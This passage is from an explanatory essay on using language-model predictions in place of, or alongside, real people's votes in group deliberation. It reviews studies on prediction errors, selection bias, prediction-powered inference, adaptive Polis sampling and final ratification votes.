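| 98 groups, using the answers people submitted | 52% | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |
| All 100 groups, using each person's last recorded answer | 24% | 62.0 points | 72.0 points |

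The last row is the comparison Shao registered in advance, but it exaggerates the gap. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, and one silent member with an outdated answer is enough to break a consensus. The first two rows are fairer, although Shao adopted them after seeing the results. The gap is large in all of these rows.

In a follow-up, Shao hid the other members' messages from each simulated participant. Chat-mode groups then agreed in only 31% of cases, compared with 87% when they could see the messages, but reasoning-mode groups agreed in 91% of cases even without them. This suggests that some of the agreement came from the same model solving the same puzzle in the same way, rather than from participants persuading each other. Predictions for different people may share errors for the same reason when one model makes them all.

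However, the task was a logic puzzle with a correct answer, not a policy question. In a small exploratory test with 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulations understated consensus instead. Students with and without experience of job-hunting held different views before the discussion. The real groups closed most of that gap, while simulated groups in the two simpler set-ups closed only about a third as much. The main result is therefore strong evidence that simulated groups can misstate consensus badly, but weak evidence that they exaggerate it on questions of opinion. It also concerns simulated discussions, which are closer to Jarrett and colleagues' digital representatives than to a proxy that rates a finished draft.

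### Who judged the selected statements

An evaluation can detect these errors only if it doesn't rely on the proxy to rate the winning statement. Fish and colleagues tested their drafting model on 1,000 random groups of four, drawn from their 100 participants. A generated statement beat one written by another member of the group in 74.5% of comparisons. But the participants never saw the generated statements, so the comparisons relied on the proxy's predictions. The 95% interval, from 73.8% to 75.2%, accounts for chance in drawing the groups but not for errors in those predictions.

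The researchers picked the generated statements at random, so selection can't have inflated the 74.5% figure. But GPT-4o both wrote and scored the statements, and if it favoured its own style of writing, that would have inflated the figure.

Another of their results is open to both problems. A single generated statement had a higher minimum score than all four members' statements in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%. If the proxy's scores were pure noise, these figures would be 20% and 50%, so taking the best of four would seem to help a lot even though the statements were no better. The real figures are well above those, but nobody can tell how much of the rise from 61.1% to 79.0% participants would have noticed.

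Boehmer and colleagues score their slates with a second prompt, which probably removes most of the winner's curse, since the low correlation between the two prompts suggests that a lucky error in one seldom recurs in the other. It doesn't remove any bias that GPT-4o has under both prompts.

The second prompt's scores also depended on which prompt's scores had guided the selection. Boehmer and colleagues note that if they had used the second prompt's scores to reassign people to statements, their system's average score would typically have risen by around 15%. Some of that rise would come from a better fit between people and statements, and some from errors in the second prompt's scores.

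Fish and colleagues got real ratings of their final slate from the second sample of 100 US residents. They matched 20 people to each of the five statements to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a level below "well". This is good evidence that the five statements covered the range of opinion in the country.

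The second sample's ratings aren't evidence that the predictions were right, because those people were matched to statements using their real ratings, not predicted ones. The original participants were assigned to statements by predicted ratings, but nobody asked them whether the assignments were correct. A simpler slate, which GPT-4o wrote in one go after reading all the original answers, did almost as well, with 78 people in the top two levels and an average rating of 5.15 against 5.31. Predicting approval person by person therefore added little on this measure.

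In the DeepMind experiments, the system predicted participants' approval, and the same participants later rated the winning draft. Bakker and colleagues found that groups agreed more often on selected drafts than on unselected ones, and this difference measures the true advantage of selection. The finding doesn't include the predicted advantage, and their reward model's scores have no natural unit, so one can't simply subtract a rating from a score.

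*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests the accuracy of predicted ratings and also collects real ratings of the texts they select. It studies Community Notes, the fact-checking comments on X. A language model drafted notes, and a simulated jury of users chose among them. On held-out existing notes, the jury picked the one that real users found most helpful 70% of the time. Recruited participants then compared the system's notes with summaries written without the scoring step, and found the selected notes more helpful in 61.5% of cases. Selection by predicted ratings therefore improved newly generated text, as it did for Bakker and colleagues. This result doesn't show how far the jury overestimated the notes it chose, because participants only compared one text with another.

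### Measuring the gap directly

To settle this, researchers would measure the gap between predicted and real approval, both for winners and for randomly chosen drafts from the same pool. They would record every prediction first. Then, for each question, participants would rate the winner and three random drafts in a random order, without knowing which was which. This requires no more reading than the Habermas Machine already does. Invented results might look like this.

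| | Predicted mean | Real mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Random drafts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

The proxy overrates drafts by 0.2 points on average, and it overrates the selected draft by a further 0.5 points. The selected draft was predicted to score 1.0 point above the average draft but scored only 0.5 above it, so selection produced half the predicted gain.

If a reward model's scores have no natural unit, researchers could use the random drafts to work out which rating each score corresponds to, then check whether the winning drafts are rated lower than their scores predict.

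Each question yields only one winning statement, so the precision of the measured gap depends more on the number of questions than on the number of participants. If the extra gap varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, it would take about 50 questions to measure its average to within 0.2 points. Hu and Tang also got imprecise estimates for their loops. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six percentage points.

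The average gap could also hide the errors that matter most to a group. The researchers should therefore report how many objections the proxy missed, separately for the winner and the random drafts. They should also compare the gaps for generic and detailed drafts, which would provide the real ratings needed to set *c* in Boehmer and colleagues' formula.

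## Combining predictions with real votes

Organisers can combine predictions with real votes by asking only some participants about a draft, collecting a few votes from each participant, or letting people check the proxy's predictions. These designs address different objections to relying on predictions alone.

### Asking a random sample and correcting the prediction

Suppose a proxy predicts that 350 of a group's 500 members (70%) would approve a statement. The organisers pick 50 members at random and ask them to vote.

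| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to approve | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Predicted to reject | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| **Total** | **29** | **21** | **50** |

The proxy predicted that 72% of these 50 people would approve, but only 58% did. The organisers therefore subtract the 14-point overestimate from 70% and get 56%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientific data in general. To estimate an average, it uses

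estimate = average prediction for everyone − average of (prediction − vote) in the sample

The same sum can be written as 58% + (70% − 72%). The votes supply the basic figure, and the proxy is used only to correct for the sample probably being two points more favourable than the whole group. If the proxy overestimated everyone by the same amount, the 70% and the 72% would rise together and the estimate would stay the same, which is why the method works even with a badly biased proxy.

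The standard error depends on how much the proxy's errors vary between people. Here the error is +1 for nine people, −1 for two and 0 for the other 39, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. The 50 votes alone would give 7.0 points. So the proxy saves little: 50 votes with its help are worth about 61 without it. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 68%, so the organisers still don't know whether a majority approves. (If the 500 were themselves a sample from a larger population, the formula would have a second term and the standard error would be 6.7.)

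*PPI++* (2023) refines this method by adjusting how much weight the proxy gets. A weight of 0 uses only the votes, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 57% with a standard error of 5.8 points, about the same as 72 votes would give without the proxy. This standard error is slightly too low because the same 50 votes are used to set the weight. If the proxy were useless, its weight would fall to about zero and it would do almost no harm.

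*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the votes used to correct them. If the model had been given the 50 votes, its predictions would look more accurate for those people than they are for the other 450, and the correction would be too small. The people who answer must also be a random sample. If opponents are more likely to ignore the request, the corrected figure will be too high.

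This design largely answers the objection that a proxy overestimates approval of the statements it selects. If the sample votes on the winning draft after the proxy has picked it, the correction removes the overestimate on average. The votes have to be new because, if organisers correct the predictions for all 16 drafts and then adopt the draft with the highest corrected figure, they are again selecting partly for errors that happen to raise a draft's figure.

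### What the correction can't repair

The correction applies to the group's total and doesn't fix any individual's prediction. In the sample, a quarter of the people predicted to approve the statement rejected it. If the sample's error rates hold for the whole group, about 88 of the 350 predicted approvals and 21 of the 150 predicted rejections are wrong. The organisers can estimate how many predictions are wrong, but they can't tell which ones outside the sample.

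The method therefore suits decisions based on a mean or a share of votes. It can't help with a rule that depends on the least satisfied participant, or with Fish and colleagues' process, which requires knowing which participants each statement represents.

The sample may include few or no members of a small minority. If 20 of the 500 members share an unusual objection, a random sample of 50 will include two of them on average, and about 12% of the time it will include none. Organisers can ask a larger share of a minority they can identify in advance, such as wheelchair users, and weight the answers to compensate. They can't do this for a minority opinion they don't know exists.

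### How many real answers a prediction is worth

Social scientists call this combination of human answers and a language model's predictions a "mixed subjects design", a term from a 2025 paper by Broska, Howes and van Loon. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured the benefit for 83 questions from two large US surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health. They predicted how each of more than three million people in census-type data would have answered, then corrected the predictions with the real survey answers.

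Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers improved estimates of averages by as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would. The best language models gave an improvement equivalent to less than 3% more respondents. In the attitudes survey, which had 3,544 respondents, a 3% gain is equivalent to interviewing about 100 more people.

The trained models need past answers to the same question, which don't exist for a newly written statement. On one question, about people's own health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a model trained on 1,000 real answers. So language models may be the best option when nobody has voted yet, even though they did worse overall.

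Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, studied the case where no real person answers the question. Simulating more respondents makes an estimate look more precise, but it only brings the estimate closer to the model's average, which may differ from the average among real people. The researchers used questions with known answers to find how many simulated responses they could include before the resulting confidence intervals missed the true answer too often.

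On US opinion questions, GPT-4o's answers gave about as much information as those of 58 real respondents, the most of the eight models tested. On school maths questions, every model's answers gave only as much as those of about 20 respondents or fewer. A yes-or-no poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, so even the best result is too imprecise for a close vote.

Both studies use people's backgrounds to predict population averages, not approval of draft statements. A proxy for a group statement usually has the participant's own opinion on the topic, so its predictions could be worth much more. Wei and Zhu give a formula for this value when predictions are well scaled. Combined with the predictions, *n* real answers are worth *n* / (1 − *r*²) real answers alone, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and answers.

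| Correlation | What 50 real votes are worth | Where a similar correlation was found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | Digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies |
| 0.5 | 67 | |
| 0.72 | 104 | Interview-based predictions in Fulay and colleagues' experiment |
| 0.9 | 263 | |

A proxy as good as the one in Fulay and colleagues' experiment would halve the number of votes needed, but only if its correlation were as high for a single draft as for their three policies.

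### Asking the people the proxy is least sure about

With a random sample, many of the questions go to people whose answers the proxy could have predicted. The alternative is to ask the people whose answers it is least certain about.

To combine predictions with real votes, organisers need to be able to trust the proxy's probabilities. A proxy is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people it gives an 80% chance of approving do approve. Organisers can then decide when the proxy should abstain. For example, they could use its prediction only when the probability is above 90% or below 10%, and ask everyone else to vote.

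Suppose a calibrated language model gives 400 of the 500 members a 95% chance of approving a draft statement and the other 100 a 50% chance. Without any real votes, we would expect 20 wrong predictions among the 400 and 50 among the 100. If organisers ask 100 members at random, about 56 wrong predictions remain. If they instead ask the 100 members with a 50% chance, about 20 remain, because the real votes replace the predictions most likely to be wrong.

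But the proxy can be calibrated overall whether the remaining 20 are scattered through the group or all share an unusual view that it fails to detect. In both cases 380 of the 400 approve, exactly as predicted. In the second case, the proxy makes a confident but wrong prediction for every member of a minority, and the organisers never ask any of them. A random sample of 100 would have included about four of them.

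Boehmer and colleagues' test on Polis votes shows how this could happen. Their two prompts disagreed about eight users, which would be a natural sign of uncertainty. Asking those eight users would have halved each prompt's errors, but it would have left out the four users both prompts got wrong.

Organisers can address this by also asking 50 of the 400 "certain" people at random, which will reach at least one of the 20 about 94% of the time. Each answer stands for eight people, so the organisers can still estimate the total. They couldn't identify the rest of the minority from two or three unexpected rejections alone, but they might be able to from the reasons these people give.

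*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) applies a related idea to surveys and allocates more human answers to the questions where predictions are hardest to correct. It chooses between questions rather than people, so it doesn't test whether a proxy can identify the participants whose votes it predicts poorly.

### Collecting some votes from everyone

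In a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan, people submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 11. A language model could predict how each participant would have voted on the others.

In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to choose a representative set of comments without filling in missing votes. One of their standards is justified representation, which is older and simpler than Fish and colleagues' balanced version. Justified representation requires that whenever at least *n*/*k* of the *n* participants all approve the same comment, at least one of them approves one of the *k* chosen comments.

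Organisers need to know more than how popular each comment is to meet this standard. Suppose half the participants approve only comment 1, the other half approve only comments 2 and 3, and the organisers can choose two. Each comment has 50% approval. Choosing 2 and 3 leaves half the participants without a comment they approve, but organisers can only see this if some people have voted on at least two of the three.

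Halpern and colleagues prove that deciding in advance who votes on which comments can require impractically many participants in the worst case. For some values of *k*, the number needed grows at least with the 11th power of the number of comments, so doubling the comments multiplies it by about 2,000.

An adaptive plan, which uses earlier votes to decide what to show next, needs far fewer:

1. Start with any *k* comments as the provisional selection.
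2. Show new participants these comments together with some of the others.
3. Score the selection. A participant's first approved comment counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so a comment gains most from people who don't yet have one they like.
4. Swap in the most promising new comment, and repeat until no addition would raise the score by much.

With this method, the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. But the guarantee is far from practical. For choosing five of 200 comments with 20 votes per person, the proven bound is about four billion participants for 95% certainty.

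The method did much better in practice than the bound suggests. Halpern and colleagues tested an improved version on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 participants. It passed a test that guarantees an even stronger standard in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular comments failed that test in 38% of cases, even with access to everyone's votes. But most of the votes were missing from the datasets, so the researchers filled them in with software and treated the completed data as the true votes.

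They doubt that filling in missing votes could provide similar guarantees in a live process. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) provides a strict way to check whether a selection is representative under every possible completion of the votes or only under some. With 95% of the votes missing, few selections would be representative under every completion.

It might be safer to use a proxy to suggest which comments each person should see, and then count only the real votes. A wrong prediction would then waste some of a participant's time instead of adding a false vote to the count. However, this approach wouldn't help people who never take part.

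Even votes that seem safe to fill in can be doubtful. Polis records the author of a comment as agreeing with it, without asking. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, used authors' earlier votes to predict their views on 6,980 of their own comments, and predicted that the author would disagree with 18.5% of them. Many of those predictions may be wrong, since people usually mean what they write, but Polis could find out by asking authors to vote.

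### Letting people inspect and correct their prediction

In the designs so far, most participants don't know what the proxy predicted for them. Letting them see and change the prediction answers the objection that nobody can contest it. It should also help atypical participants, who know things about themselves that their profiles don't contain.

A small trial suggests that inspection is less reliable than it sounds. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on AI agents that would represent their household energy preferences. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview, each participant corrected the description and tested how the agent answered. Most came to feel that it represented them well.

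Participants and agents then separately answered questions about five energy scenarios. Their agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers varied less and were more decisive than the people's. Fell argues that taking part in the design can make people trust an agent too much. With 12 participants, the study can't show how common this is, but it does show that people can feel represented by an agent that predicts their answers incorrectly. Organisers should therefore ask people for some votes before showing them the predictions. Overly decisive agents would also undermine the design that asks people to vote only when the predictions are uncertain.

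Corrections can be strategic too. A participant who sees the predictions could lower their predicted approval of every draft except their favourite. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models how people choose what to reveal to an AI that represents them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested several tactics in 5,947 simulated discussions about how to divide a budget. Simulated people gained influence by telling their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating exact figures also helped, but exaggerated figures helped less than honest ones.

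In the same project, 746 real people tried three ways of contributing to a budget. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak on their behalf, or gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. On a scale where the single model is 0 and joining the discussion is 100, being represented by an agent scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. People evidently found representation acceptable, but these ratings don't measure whether the agents represented them accurately.

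A veto goes further by letting a participant cancel a predicted vote before it counts. No trials of this seem to have been published yet. Its main weakness is that silence counts as agreement with the prediction. In the example with 500 members, if 30% of those with a wrong prediction notice and correct it, recorded approval falls from 70% to 66%, while real approval is about 57%. An opt-in rule, which counts a prediction only if the person confirms it, avoids this problem, but the confirmation is then simply a vote.

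### Ratifying the final text

The most direct safeguard is to have everyone vote on the final proposed statement, with the option of adopting nothing. This meets more of the earlier objections than any other design, because participants authorise the text themselves, and missed objections and inflated scores no longer decide whether the group adopts it. If 500 people each take a minute to vote, that is about eight hours of their combined time.

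Simulated participants can't replace real people in a ratification vote. Before the budget experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied with the text that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The organisers would have learned almost nothing from asking them to ratify it.

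The vote should also come after any discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the survey records of 498 people in a 2017 South Korean deliberation about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the participants' starting opinions or how those opinions changed, so they would have predicted the final vote poorly.

Low turnout can weaken ratification. If 100 of the 500 members vote and 60 approve, the result shows only what those 100 think, and filling in the other 400 with predictions would again substitute predictions for votes. Organisers can set a minimum turnout in advance, remind people who haven't voted, and publish the real count separately from any predictions.

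A yes-or-no vote on the proxy's chosen draft also can't show whether the proxy discarded a better one, so organisers could add two or three randomly chosen drafts to the ballot.
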